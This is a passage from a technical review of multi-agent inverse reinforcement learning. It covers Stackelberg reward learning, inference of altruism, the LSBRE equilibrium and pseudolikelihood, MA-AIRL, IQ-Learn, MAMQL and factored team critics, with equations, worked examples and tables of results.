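The leader can also choose its policies based on what it has learned so far. Bergerault and colleagues assume that the follower's reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. After a warm-up phase, their algorithm repeats three steps:

- Find the weights that make all of the follower's past choices most probable.
- Choose the leader policy whose response should be most informative about the weights that are still uncertain.
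- Record one follower choice and add it to the data.

The algorithm measures how informative a policy is by its Fisher information, which here is $\lambda^2$ times the covariance of the features under the follower's predicted choices. A policy is informative if the follower is likely to vary its choice between actions with different features. The algorithm gives the most weight to feature combinations on which it has little data.

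After $K$ observations, the leader's loss is at most of order $d/\sqrt{K}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Bergerault and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee an expected loss that shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{K}$ in every game. The upper bound requires a warm-up phase whose length grows exponentially with $\lambda$ times the largest possible size of the weights, again because a follower that nearly best-responds rarely reveals how bad its worse actions are. In practice, the algorithm can run with a shorter warm-up or none.

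They tested it on a simulation of Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, based on recorded elephant movements. Rangers choose a probability for each of 23 patrol routes, and a poacher responds by choosing one of 23 locations. The poacher's true reward is proportional to the value of the location times $1 - \frac{2}{3}c$, where $c$ is the fraction of the location that the patrol covers. The algorithm has to learn the three weights on value, coverage and their product.

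For the rangers' original goal, the active method performed at least about as well as the alternatives, including methods that learned from poachers' responses to an already optimal patrol. Its advantage over those methods was clearer when the researchers gave the rangers new priorities and reused the inferred reward without collecting more data. A single patrol policy gives 22 log odds for only three unknown weights, so one policy would usually be enough with unlimited data. The test therefore shows that choosing policies can speed up learning, but not that this choice overcomes the impossibility result. The simulated poachers also followed the softmax rule exactly, with a known $\lambda$.

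### Separating altruism from an agent's own reward

If an agent helps another, it may care about the other's welfare or simply benefit from the result. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, model the reward that guides agent $i$ in a group of $n$ agents as

$$R_i(s,a) = r_i(s,a_i) + \frac{\alpha_i}{n-1}\sum_{k \ne i}r_k(s,a_k).$$

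The intrinsic reward $r_i$ is what agent $i$ wants for itself. The altruism level $\alpha_i$ is zero for a selfish agent, positive for one that wants others to do well, and negative for one that wants them to do badly. Each agent applies its altruism level equally to all the others and knows what they want.

In a one-shot game, altruism of this kind doesn't affect behaviour, because another agent's intrinsic reward depends only on that agent's own action. Agent $i$ can't change that reward by acting differently. Altruism of this kind affects choices only when an agent's action changes the states that the others will face later.

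Even if the observer knows the altruism levels, potential-based shaping leaves the intrinsic rewards ambiguous. Villin and Dimitrakakis reduce this ambiguity by observing agents in different groups. For a selfish agent, a change in the intrinsic reward goes unnoticed in both groups only if there are functions $c$ and $c'$ such that, for every state and action,

$$c(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}\bar{P}_i(s' \mid s,a_i)\,c(s') = c'(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}\bar{P}'_i(s' \mid s,a_i)\,c'(s').$$

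The averages $\bar{P}_i$ and $\bar{P}'_i$ differ because the agent's partners behave differently in the two groups. If the averages differ enough, the only solutions have $c$ and $c'$ equal to the same constant, so the observer can recover the intrinsic reward up to a constant. This works because $r_i$ depends only on the agent's own action. If $r_i$ could also depend on the partners' actions, the observer still couldn't detect shaping of the reward for each joint action in either group.

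An altruistic agent's behaviour also depends on its partners' rewards, so the observer must work those out too. Villin and Dimitrakakis state that if every agent appears in two sufficiently different groups, the observer can determine the altruism levels exactly and the intrinsic rewards up to a constant. This result does not hold if an agent's partners in both groups have an intrinsic reward of zero everywhere, because its altruism towards them then has no effect on $R_i$ and no recording can reveal it.

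The paper also wrongly states that a given set of rewards has only one quantal response equilibrium. This doesn't affect the inversion, which starts from the observed policies and so doesn't need to predict which equilibrium the agents will play. But one of the paper's two inference methods computes an equilibrium for each candidate reward, and could compare the recordings with an equilibrium the agents weren't playing. The other method first infers the policies and then favours rewards for which each policy is close to the softmax response to the others.

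In simulated games with three players, 512 states and a pool of four agents, the second method had an altruism error of 0.024 when the recordings covered four groups, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. With the same amount of data from one group, its error was 0.352. The method that computes equilibria had an error of only 0.059 with one group, compared with 0.040 with four. According to the theory, one group leaves the rewards ambiguous, so this method's accuracy with one group probably depends partly on its prior assumptions about the rewards.

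Villin and Dimitrakakis also tested the second method on a kitchen game based on *Overcooked*, with three simulated chefs who worked in pairs and were slightly antisocial. They used the inferred intrinsic rewards to build a new partner with any chosen level of altruism, and compared it with a partner built from the true rewards. On the same scale, the remaining chef's performance with the two partners differed by 0.025 when the recordings covered all three pairs and by 0.330 when they covered only one.

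## Responding to actions instead of policies

Under the fixed-point condition, each agent responds to how often the others take each action. In 2019, Yu and colleagues based a method for inferring rewards on what they call a logistic stochastic best response equilibrium (LSBRE), in which each agent instead responds to the actions the others have actually chosen.

### A chain of softmax responses

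In a one-round game, start with any joint action. The agents then take turns, and each replaces its action with a random draw from

$$P_i(a_i \mid a_{-i}) = \frac{\exp(\lambda r_i(a_i,a_{-i}))}{\sum_{b_i}\exp(\lambda r_i(b_i,a_{-i}))},$$

where $a_{-i}$ now stands for the others' current actions. Repeating this produces a Markov chain, a random sequence in which the next joint action depends only on the current one. Softmax gives every action some probability, so the chain can reach any joint action from any other. In the long run it spends a fixed share of its time at each joint action, wherever it started. These shares form the chain's stationary distribution, which is the LSBRE joint policy.

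For Markov games with a fixed last step, Yu and colleagues define a chain for each state, working backwards from the last step and replacing the reward with a return that includes an entropy bonus. Agents take turns in the chain only to define the probability of each joint action. In the game itself, they still act simultaneously, once per step.

The formula for $P_i$ contains no average over the others' actions. Averaging comes in only when we ask how often agent $i$ takes an action overall. With two players, the answer is

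$$\pi_i(a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i})\,P_i(a_i \mid a_{-i}).$$

This is an average of softmaxes, while the fixed-point condition takes the softmax of an average.

Other researchers had already studied such chains under the name "logit dynamics". In *Mixing Time and Stationary Expected Social Welfare of Logit Dynamics* (2010), Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues credit Blume with the first analysis and propose the stationary distribution as a solution concept, partly because every game has exactly one. In their version, a randomly chosen player moves at each step. *Metastability of Asymptotically Well-Behaved Potential Games* (2012) calls this distribution the "logit equilibrium", which is easy to confuse with logit quantal response equilibrium.

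### How the predictions differ

In the coordination game, where each player gets 1 for a match, a player with $\lambda = 1$ responds to A by choosing A with probability $e/(e+1) = 0.731$, and responds to B by choosing B with the same probability. The stationary distribution therefore gives each matching pair $e$ times the probability of each mismatched pair, and the players match 73% of the time. Under the fixed-point condition, they choose independently and give each action probability 1/2, so they match half the time.

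The table compares the two predictions at $\lambda = 1$. For the crossing, where each driver receives 2 for going alone and −4 if both go, it uses the symmetric solution.

| Outcome | Fixed-point condition | LSBRE |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination game: actions match | 50% | 73.1% |
| Crossing: exactly one driver goes | 48% | 92.9% |
| Crossing: both wait | 36% | 6.3% |
| Crossing: both go | 16% | 0.9% |

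In the coordination game, each player chooses A half the time under both models. LSBRE produces more matches only because it allows the players' actions to be correlated. Agents who move simultaneously need some way to correlate their actions, such as a shared signal (e.g. a traffic light) or a glance at each other before moving, but LSBRE doesn't specify one.

LSBRE also gives a single solution even when the fixed-point condition has several. At $\lambda = 3$, the fixed-point condition has three solutions in the coordination game, while under LSBRE the players match 95% of the time, equally often on A and on B. However, the chain can take a long time to reach this balance. At $\lambda = 10$, players who have matched on A stay there for about 22,000 turns on average before one switches. Auletta and colleagues prove that in coordination games, the time the chain needs to approach its stationary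 distribution grows exponentially with $\lambda$.

As $\lambda$ goes to infinity, limits of logit quantal response equilibria are always Nash equilibria, but limits of LSBRE may not be. In matching pennies with unequal stakes, the column player chooses Left 20% of the time in the Nash equilibrium. Under LSBRE, players with very high $\lambda$ cycle through the four outcomes, and the column player chooses Left half the time. If both players have the same $\lambda$, the probability of Left under LSBRE never falls below about 42%. In periods 33 to 48 of Ochs's experiment, people chose Left 30% of the time, which the fixed-point condition fitted almost exactly.

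### Compatible and incompatible responses

Each $P_i$ is a conditional distribution over one agent's action given the others' actions. The $P_i$ are compatible if a single joint distribution has all of them as its conditionals. The chain is then a Gibbs sampler, a standard method for drawing from a joint distribution by redrawing one variable at a time.

For two players in a one-round game, we can work out when this happens. If $\pi$ is such a joint distribution, then

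$$\pi(a,b) = P_1(a \mid b)\,\pi_2(b) = P_2(b \mid a)\,\pi_1(a).$$

Taking logarithms and collecting terms shows that the difference in rewards must split into one part for each player's action:

$$r_1(a,b) - r_2(a,b) = f(a) + g(b).$$

Conversely, if the difference splits this way, let $\Phi(a,b) = r_1(a,b) - g(b)$, which also equals $r_2(a,b) + f(a)$. When either player switches action, $\Phi$ changes by the same amount as that player's reward. Game theorists call $\Phi$ a potential. The joint distribution proportional to $\exp(\lambda\Phi(a,b))$ has the required conditionals.

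Yu and colleagues give shared rewards as an example of compatibility, since the difference is then zero. The crossing is also compatible, although the drivers' rewards differ. Here $f$ is 2 if the first driver goes, $g$ is −2 if the second goes, and each is otherwise zero.

When responses are compatible, a turn by any agent leaves the stationary distribution unchanged, so the order of turns doesn't matter. But the agents must take turns. *The price of anarchy and stability in general noisy best-response dynamics* (2015) points out that the dynamics depend on the rule for who revises and when. If both players in the coordination game always revised simultaneously, each responding to the other's previous action, they would match only half the time.

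Ordinary matching pennies, where the row player wants a match and the payoffs are 1 and −1, is incompatible. At $\lambda = 1$, the player who has just moved gets the outcome it wants 88% of the time, so the actions match 88% of the time after the row player moves and 12% after the column player moves. Yu and colleagues update the agents in a fixed order, so the LSBRE of this game depends on which agent updates last.

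Takabatake and Akaho (2026), in *Reconsidering Dependency Networks from an Information Geometry Perspective*, describe the general pattern for incompatible conditionals. Updating the variables in a fixed order leads to a cycle of distributions, one for each position in the order, while choosing the next variable at random gives a single stationary distribution. Auletta and colleagues show that in matching pennies this stationary distribution makes all four outcomes equally likely at every $\lambda$. The row player therefore matches half the time whichever action the column player takes, even though the chain's update rule makes the row player match 88% of the time on its turn.

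Heckerman and colleagues had noted both problems in 2000, in their work on dependency networks, which build a joint distribution from separately learned conditionals. They argue in the section *Definition and Basic Properties* that conditionals learned from the same data should be almost compatible, and Yu and colleagues appeal to this argument. But in a game, the rewards determine the softmax responses, and in matching pennies these responses are incompatible however much data an observer has.

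The problem is limited when a game is close to a potential game. Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2011), in *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games*, compare a game with a nearby potential game in which each player's gain from switching actions differs from that in the original game by at most $\delta$. With $h$ joint actions, each stationary probability is within $\tanh(\lambda\delta(h-1))$ of the value that the potential gives. For $\lambda = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this bound is 0.03 for two players with two actions each, but 0.66 for four cars with three actions each, which is too large to be useful.

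### Replacing the joint likelihood

Yu and colleagues assume that the demonstrators follow an LSBRE for unknown rewards. The natural way to estimate these rewards is to choose the parameters $\omega$ that make the recorded joint actions most probable. This requires the stationary distribution for every candidate $\omega$, and that distribution has no closed form in general. Even when there is a potential, the normalizing constant is a sum over all joint actions. For ten agents with five actions each, the sum has almost ten million terms in every state.

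Their solution is pseudolikelihood, which Besag introduced in the 1970s. It replaces the probability of the joint action with the product of each agent's conditional probability, so the estimate maximizes

$$\sum_{(s,a)}\sum_i \log P_i(a_i \mid a_{-i},s;\omega_i),$$

where the outer sum runs over the recorded states and joint actions. Each conditional needs only a sum over one agent's actions, so ten agents require ten sums of five terms.

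Suppose two players in the coordination game match in 731 of 1,000 rounds. With $\lambda = 1$, maximizing the pseudolikelihood estimates the reward for matching as $\log(731/269) = 1.00$, which is correct if the players follow an LSBRE.

An observer can learn more about rewards from demonstrations under this model than under the fixed-point condition, because the observer can directly compare an agent's responses to different joint actions by the others. At the four-car intersection, the observer learns two return differences for each of the 27 combinations of the other cars' actions, or 54 per state instead of two. Potential-based shaping still leaves the rewards ambiguous.

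This extra information is reliable only if the players respond to each other's actions. If the players in the coordination game instead respond to each other's policies at $\lambda = 1$, they match half the time. Pseudolikelihood then gives a reward of $\log 1 = 0$, and the observer wrongly concludes that they don't care about matching.

Yu and colleagues prove that the pseudolikelihood estimates approach the true parameters as the number of demonstrations grows. This holds if the conditionals in the data are the agents' softmax responses, as they are in the compatible case. It can fail in the incompatible case, even when the demonstrators follow an LSBRE exactly. In matching pennies with random turns, all outcomes are equally likely, so the estimated stakes are zero. With fixed turns and the column player moving last, the actions match 12% of the time. The estimate is correct for the column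 player but has the wrong sign for the row player, so an observer would conclude that both players want to mismatch and that the game is cooperative.

### The discriminator and the policies

In a game with many steps, even one agent's conditional is expensive to compute, because it depends on returns that change with the candidate rewards. Yu and colleagues avoid solving for these returns with multi-agent adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (MA-AIRL), which extends a single-agent method called AIRL. For each agent, the algorithm trains a reward estimate $f_i$ and a policy $q_i$. It combines them in a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability that an action came from the demonstrations:

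$$D_i(s,a) = \frac{\exp(f_i(s,a))}{\exp(f_i(s,a)) + q_i(a_i \mid s)}.$$

Training alternates between two steps:

- Adjust $f_i$ to make $D_i$ high on the demonstrations and low on the learners' own play, by maximizing the average of $\log D_i$ on the former plus the average of $\log(1-D_i)$ on the latter.
- Adjust $q_i$ by reinforcement learning, with $\log D_i - \log(1-D_i)$ as the reward.

Since $D_i/(1-D_i) = \exp(f_i)/q_i$, the policy's reward simplifies to

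$$f_i(s,a) - \log q_i(a_i \mid s).$$

The second term averages to the entropy of the policy, so each agent maximizes its estimated reward plus an entropy bonus, with $\lambda = 1$.

In the implemented version, as Jeon, Barde and colleagues (2020) restate it in *Scalable Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Actor-Attention-Critic*, the reward estimate depends on the agent's own action and the next state:

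$$f_i(s,a_i,s') = g_i(s,a_i) + \gamma h_i(s') - h_i(s).$$

The function $h_i$ is meant to absorb potential-based shaping, leaving $g_i$ as the estimate of the reward itself.

### Why the average returns

An LSBRE response depends on the other agents' actions, but the policy $q_i(a_i \mid s)$ that MA-AIRL trains depends only on the state. This difference brings back the fixed-point condition. In a one-round game, if the other agents keep to their policies $q_{-i}$, agent $i$ maximizes

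$$\sum_{a_i}q_i(a_i \mid s)\left[\sum_{a_{-i}}q_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\,f_i(s,a_i,a_{-i}) - \log q_i(a_i \mid s)\right].$$

This is expected value plus entropy, so the maximizer is again a softmax, here of the estimated reward averaged over the others' actions:

$$q_i(a_i \mid s) \propto \exp\left(\sum_{a_{-i}}q_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\,f_i(s,a_i,a_{-i})\right).$$

When there are later steps, the soft return computed from $f_i$ replaces $f_i$. If all the policies are simultaneously optimal, they satisfy the soft version of the fixed-point condition with $\lambda = 1$.

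Haynam and colleagues attribute the averaged condition to Yu and colleagues and refer readers to the section that introduces LSBRE for the condition's link to entropy. The condition describes the policies that MA-AIRL trains, not LSBRE itself. It also corrects the definition of logit quantal response equilibrium that Yu and colleagues give as background.

The mismatch limits what the algorithm can copy. Suppose the demonstrators play the coordination game and match 73% of the time, as LSBRE predicts at $\lambda = 1$. The learners choose independently. If they choose evenly, the best discriminator based on both players' actions has

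$$f_i(a) = \log\frac{p_E(a)}{q_{-i}(a_{-i})},$$

where $p_E(a)$ is the probability of the joint action in the demonstrations. This gives $\log 0.731$ for a match and $\log 0.269$ for a mismatch, a difference of 1, so the inferred reward is correct. With this reward, choosing evenly is optimal for both learners. Training can therefore settle on the right reward with policies that match only half the time.

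If each discriminator receives only its own player's action, it can't recover the reward either. The demonstrators and the learners both choose A half the time, so $f_i$ is the same for A and B. Jeon and colleagues describe both designs and call this one "decentralized". In a game with several steps, the next state can still carry some information about the other players' actions.

### The 2019 experiments

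Yu and colleagues tested MA-AIRL on three simulated tasks, using 200 episodes of demonstrations:

- **Cooperative navigation.** Three agents try to cover three landmarks without colliding.
- **Cooperative communication.** A speaker that cannot move tells a listener which landmark to approach.
- **Competitive keep-away.** One agent tries to reach a landmark while an opponent tries to keep it away.

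The baseline was MA-GAIL, which Song, Ren and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. They start from Nash equilibrium and also train one discriminator per agent, and their joint policy is the product of individual policies. Each discriminator is an ordinary classifier with no separate reward estimate.

In navigation, the demonstrators had an average return of −43.2, compared with −47.5 for MA-AIRL and −52.8 for the baseline, MA-GAIL. MA-AIRL's shortfall relative to the demonstrators was less than half of MA-GAIL's.

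The researchers also measured how closely the learned rewards followed the true ones, using the Pearson correlation, which measures how close the relationship is to a straight line, and the Spearman correlation, which compares only the rankings. Bergerson reproduces the results. The keep-away figures are averages over the two agents.

| Task | Pearson, MA-GAIL | Pearson, MA-AIRL | Spearman, MA-GAIL | Spearman, MA-AIRL |
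|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 0.556 | 0.882 | 0.792 | 0.934 |
| Communication | 0.612 | 0.848 | 0.879 | 0.936 |
| Keep-away | 0.445 | 0.694 | 0.538 | 0.721 |

MA-AIRL did better in every comparison, but MA-GAIL was a weak baseline for learning rewards. As MA-GAIL's policies approach the demonstrators', its discriminator can no longer distinguish between them, and its output approaches one half everywhere. Jeon and colleagues conclude that this output can't serve as a reward function. They add that the 2019 tests involved few agents and did not rigorously examine how much interaction with the environment the methods needed.

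The results are also weak evidence about whether LSBRE is the right model of the demonstrators. Both methods train policies that ignore the other agents' current actions, so the comparison mainly tests the design of the discriminator. The demonstrators were agents trained with ACKTR, an actor-critic algorithm, and each had its own policy. They didn't take turns responding to each other's actions, so the demonstrations lacked the correlation that distinguishes LSBRE.

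Bergerson describes a later test of an LSBRE-based method on recordings of road users at three shared spaces in Vancouver and New York City. Correlated actions are more plausible there because road users can signal to each other and adjust before they commit. Bergerson reports that the method succeeded but cautions that its results may not carry over to places with other norms.

A more direct test is to check, over many visits to the same state, whether one agent's action helps predict another's. It doesn't under the fixed-point condition, because the agents randomize independently, but it usually does under LSBRE. In the coordination game at $\lambda = 1$, knowing one agent's action raises the accuracy of the best prediction of the other's from 50% to 73%. Correlation alone would not prove that agents follow an LSBRE, since they might be reacting to something missing from the recordings,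 such as a traffic light.

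## Learning marginal critics from demonstrations

MA-AIRL trains reward estimates and policies against each other, so every change in the rewards requires more reinforcement learning. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) avoids this for a single agent by training only a critic and computing both the policy and the reward from it. Multi-Agent Marginal Q-Learning from Demonstrations (MAMQL), by Haynam and colleagues, extends the idea to several agents by training one marginal critic for each.

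### From an adversarial game to one objective

IQ-Learn starts from the same problem as the adversarial methods. The learner looks for a reward that favours the demonstrator over every other policy:

$$\max_r\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_E[r(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[r(s,a)] - H(\pi) - \psi(r).$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_E$ averages over the demonstrator's states and actions, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ averages over those that the policy $\pi$ produces. Both weight step $t$ in proportion to $\gamma^t$. $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy averaged with the same weights, and $\psi(r)$ is a regularization penalty that keeps the rewards from growing without limit. The rationality parameter is 1.

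Garg and colleagues replace both unknowns with a critic $Q$:

- **Reward.** Rearranging the soft Bellman equation gives $r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)V(s')$. For a fixed policy, each reward corresponds to exactly one critic, so searching over critics covers every possible reward.
- **Policy.** For a given critic, the softmax of $Q$ solves the inner minimization, and the soft value is $V(s) = \log\sum_a\exp(Q(s,a))$.

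Under the softmax policy, average reward plus entropy equals $1-\gamma$ times the soft value of the starting state $s_0$. Substituting this leaves a single maximization over critics:

$$\max_Q\;\mathbb{E}_E\left[Q(s,a) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)V(s')\right] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[V(s_0)] - \psi.$$

Garg and colleagues prove that this objective is concave in $Q$, so every local maximum is global. The proof treats the value of each action in each state as a separate variable, so it doesn't carry over to the parameters of a neural network.

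Without the regularizer, the objective is equivalent to behaviour cloning. Along any run of the game, the discounted sum of $V(s_t) - \gamma V(s_{t+1})$ telescopes to $V(s_0)$, because each later value is added once and subtracted once. Applied to the demonstrations, this turns the objective into the average of $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, the log probability of the recorded action, which behaviour cloning also maximizes. Only the regularizer therefore connects the values of different states.

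In practice, Garg and colleagues also use the telescoping sum to estimate the term for the starting state from ordinary transitions, which made training more stable. Performance was best when half the transitions came from the demonstrations and half from the learner's own play. An offline version uses only the demonstrations.

### The chi-squared regularizer

The usual regularizer is the average squared reward on the demonstrations, divided by $4\alpha$. Each implied reward $x$ then contributes

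$$\phi(x) = x - \frac{x^2}{4\alpha}$$

to the objective. The name comes from the chi-squared divergence, which this penalty makes the learner minimize between its own visits and actions and the demonstrator's. The concavity proof needs $\phi$ to be increasing, which is true for rewards below $2\alpha$. The rewards at the solution satisfy this, but those during training may not.

The penalty also determines which rewards the method returns. Rewards that differ only by shaping explain the behaviour equally well, and the penalty favours those that are small on the recorded transitions, but the true rewards are not guaranteed to be the smallest.

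The price is some loss of accuracy even with unlimited data. In a one-shot game where the demonstrator takes action $a$ with probability $p(a)$, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

$$Q(a) = 2\alpha\left(1 - \frac{\pi(a)}{p(a)}\right).$$

If the learner copied the demonstrator exactly, every value would be zero and the softmax would be uniform, so an exact copy is possible only if the demonstrator chooses uniformly. Suppose recorded drivers at the crossing go 40% of the time, which puts the value of going 0.40 below that of waiting. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the learned policy goes 45% of the time and the inferred gap is only 0.20. With $\alpha = 5$, these figures are 41% and 0.37. The learned policy is more random than the demonstrator because the objective rewards entropy as well as a close match.

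IQ-Learn nevertheless imitates well from little data. On Humanoid, a simulated walking task, it scored 5,227 after one demonstration, compared with 5,313 for the expert and 233 for GAIL, the adversarial method that MA-GAIL extends. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the inferred rewards correlated at 0.99 with the true ones. Garg and colleagues caution that the inferred rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, so they are hard to reuse when the dynamics change.

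### One critic for each agent

MAMQL applies the same objective to the one-agent problem that each agent faces when the others' policies are fixed. Agent $i$'s marginal critic $\bar{Q}_i(s,a_i)$ supplies its softmax policy and its soft value $V_i(s)$. With $\lambda = 1$, where the entropy weight of Haynam and colleagues matches the softmax, training repeats three steps:

- Let the current policies play together in a simulator and store the transitions.
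- Adjust each marginal critic to increase that agent's objective.
- Fit a separate model of each agent's reward to the reward that its critic implies.

The objective for agent $i$ is

$$J_i = \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\phi\left(\bar{Q}_i(s,a_i) - \gamma V_i(s')\right)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[V_i(s) - \gamma V_i(s')\right],$$

where $D$ is the set of demonstrations and $\pi$ is the current joint policy. The formula contains no sum over the other agents' actions. Those actions affect the next state $s'$, so averaging over the data also averages over what the others did.

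Agent $i$ plays against the others' recorded behaviour in the first term and against their learned policies in the second. This mismatch does not matter if the transitions have the right discount weights, because the second term then telescopes to the value of the starting state, whoever is playing. But it does mean that each critic learns to respond to the demonstrators and not to the other learners.

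The learned policies therefore satisfy the fixed-point condition for the true payoffs only to the extent that they match the recorded policies. In the crossing example with $\alpha = 0.5$, both learned drivers go 45% of the time. Against an opponent who does this, going is worth −0.69 under the true payoffs, and the softmax response is to go 33% of the time. The critics don't reflect the opponent's higher rate because they were learned from recordings of drivers who went 40% of the time.

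The third step recovers a reward $\hat{r}_i(s,a)$ that depends on everyone's actions. Its target is $\bar{Q}_i(s,a_i) - \gamma V_i(s')$, which depends on the others' actions only through the next state. At the one-shot crossing, an accurate marginal critic assigns the action "go" a value of −0.40. A regression that matched this target for each joint action would give "go" a reward of −0.40 whatever the other driver does, although the true reward is −4 if the other driver goes and 2 if the other driver waits. The demonstrations don't determine how the reward varies with the other driver's action, so a reward model over joint actions can appear to contain information that the data don't provide.

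### The error from one sampled next state

The exact chi-squared penalty squares the difference between $\bar{Q}_i$ and the discounted average of $V_i$ over possible next states. A recorded transition contains only one next state, so the learner squares the difference for that state instead. On average this gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\bar{Q}_i - \gamma V_i(s')\right)^2\right] = \left(\bar{Q}_i - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_i(s')]\right)^2 + \gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}(V_i(s')).$$

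The last term is a bias that more data cannot remove. Suppose that after some action the next state is worth 2 with probability 0.6 and −4 with probability 0.4. The variance is 8.64, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.5$ the extra penalty is 3.5. This is the penalty that a reward of about 2.6 would incur, and it applies even if the action's true reward is zero.

This term doesn't contain $\bar{Q}_i(s,a_i)$, so it has no direct effect on the value of the current action. Training can reduce it only by moving the values of the possible next states closer together. The critic then underestimates how much better one outcome is than another, and the error spreads back to earlier choices that make one of those outcomes more likely.

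With a single agent in a deterministic simulator, the next state is certain, so the bias disappears. In a game, the other agents' random choices make the next state uncertain given one agent's action, even when the joint action determines it. A joint critic avoids this bias because it takes all the agents' actions as input. Marginal critics are most prone to it when the other agents are unpredictable and their actions have large consequences later.

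If a learner can draw two independent next states for the same state and action, it can remove the bias by multiplying the two differences instead of squaring one. The reward regression doesn't have this problem because its target contains $V_i(s')$ rather than its square.

### Tests on three simulated games

Haynam and colleagues tested MAMQL on a game called Gems, on *Overcooked*, and on the four-car intersection. The table shows the average rewards of the experts who supplied the demonstrations, of MAMQL, and of a direct extension of IQ-Learn with joint critics.

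| | Gems | *Overcooked* | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |
| IQ-Learn with joint critics | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |

The results vary widely between games. At the intersection, MAMQL scores about the same as the experts and more than five times as much as the joint-critic version. If every car either arrives or crashes, and nothing else affects the score, MAMQL's average of 1.71 means that about 5% of cars crash, and the joint-critic version's 0.31 means that about 28% do. On Gems, MAMQL scores only 14% more than the joint-critic version. In *Overcooked*, it scores well above that version but earns only 54% of the experts' reward.

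One possible reason for the joint critics' poor result at the intersection is how they compute the soft value. The direct extension takes the soft maximum over joint actions, as if the agent could choose everyone's actions. At the two-driver crossing, a softmax over the first driver's payoffs for the four joint actions has that driver going 79% of the time, mostly expecting the other to wait. If both drivers reason this way, they go at the same time in 62% of cases, compared with 16% in the symmetric solution of the fixed-point condition.

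Haynam and colleagues say that MAMQL often outperforms earlier multi-agent methods by a factor of two to five or more in average reward, sample efficiency and reward recovery. Its advantage in average reward over joint-critic IQ-Learn is that large only at the intersection. MA-AIRL also scored poorly, but this may partly reflect limited training, since Jeon and colleagues had already found that it needs a lot of interaction with the environment.

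The table has no error bars, so the difference on Gems could be within the normal variation between training runs. The paper also reports dataset sizes sometimes in steps and sometimes in episodes, which makes it hard to judge how much data each result required. Others can repeat the tests with the public code, USC-Lira's *Multi-Agent Marginal Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, which includes a training command for the intersection.

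The tests also do not show that the fixed-point condition describes the demonstrators. A good score shows that MAMQL can copy the experts, which were trained networks. Haynam and colleagues did not check whether the experts' policies were softmax responses to one another, which would require comparing their choices with their actual returns. People could be further from the condition, since their errors are often systematic.

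### Factored critics for teams

If all agents share one reward, a learner can train a single critic for the team. But the critic's size is a problem because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. In many team games, each agent also observes only part of the state, so it can't compute a policy that depends on the full state.

Bui, Mai and Nguyen, in *Inverse Factorized Soft Q-Learning for Cooperative Multi-agent Imitation Learning* (2024), build the team's critic from individual ones. Agent $i$ has a critic $Q_i(o_i,a_i)$ that depends on its own observation $o_i$ and action, and a soft value $V_i(o_i)$. Two mixing networks combine them:

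$$Q_{\text{tot}} = -M_Q(-Q_1,\dots,-Q_n), \qquad V_{\text{tot}} = M_V(V_1,\dots,V_n).$$

Additional networks compute the mixing weights from the full state, which the learner uses only during training. After training, each agent acts according to the softmax of its own critic. The team's objective is the IQ-Learn objective with $Q_{\text{tot}}$ and $V_{\text{tot}}$ in place of $Q$ and $V$.

Bui and colleagues require "individual-global consistency", meaning that the joint policy optimal for the team's objective must be the same as the collection of policies optimal for the individual objectives. The mixing networks guarantee this because their weights are never negative, so $V_{\text{tot}}$ never falls when some $V_i$ rises. The inner problem favours policies that maximise $V_{\text{tot}}$, and each $V_i$ is largest when agent $i$ uses the softmax of its own critic.

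The networks also use convex activation functions, which make $V_{\text{tot}}$ convex and $Q_{\text{tot}}$ concave in the individual critics. The objective is therefore concave for fixed mixing weights, although training changes those weights too. Bui and colleagues also state that it is strictly concave, with a unique solution for the critics, but this is wrong in general. With one agent and a mixing network that leaves values unchanged, the unregularized objective is again the log probability of the recorded actions, and adding the same number to all of a state's values doesn't change it.

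The printed training loss also has a sign error in the regularized term. Completing the square shows that the error lowers every implied reward by 2. This shift has no effect in a task that never ends, but where agents can influence when an episode ends, it would make ending early more attractive.

The tests used battles from the strategy game StarCraft II and a contest called Gold Miner, with 4,096 demonstrations for each task. The table shows the learned teams' win rates. "Independent IQ-Learn" trains each agent separately on its own observations, and "summed IQ-Learn" adds the individual values instead of using a mixing network.

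| Task | Experts | Factored | Summed IQ-Learn | Independent IQ-Learn | MA-AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, Protoss, 5 against 5 | 86.7% | 72.7% | 39.8% | 33.6% | 42.6% |
| StarCraft, Terran, 10 against 10 | 81.7% | 72.7% | 35.9% | 14.1% | 2.3% |
| StarCraft, Zerg, 10 against 10 | 76.3% | 59.4% | 17.2% | 16.4% | 1.2% |
| Gold Miner, hard | 69.8% | 39.8% | 11.7% | 6.6% | 17.2% |

The factored method won more often than every alternative on all nine StarCraft and Gold Miner tasks. It did less well on three simpler navigation and communication tasks. Behaviour cloning earned higher average rewards on two of these, −18.3 compared with −20.5 on one and −20.5 compared with −24.2 on the other.

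Independent IQ-Learn is the closest of these baselines to MAMQL because both train each agent's critic on that agent's own actions. Its low win rates suggest that separate training can fail in larger teams. But its critics had only local observations, while MAMQL's critics use the full state, so the results don't show how MAMQL would have performed.

### What factoring assumes

Factoring requires a shared goal, because the mixing networks produce one value for the whole team. At the intersection, each car's goal is to go first, so there is no single team value. Marginal critics let each agent have its own reward.

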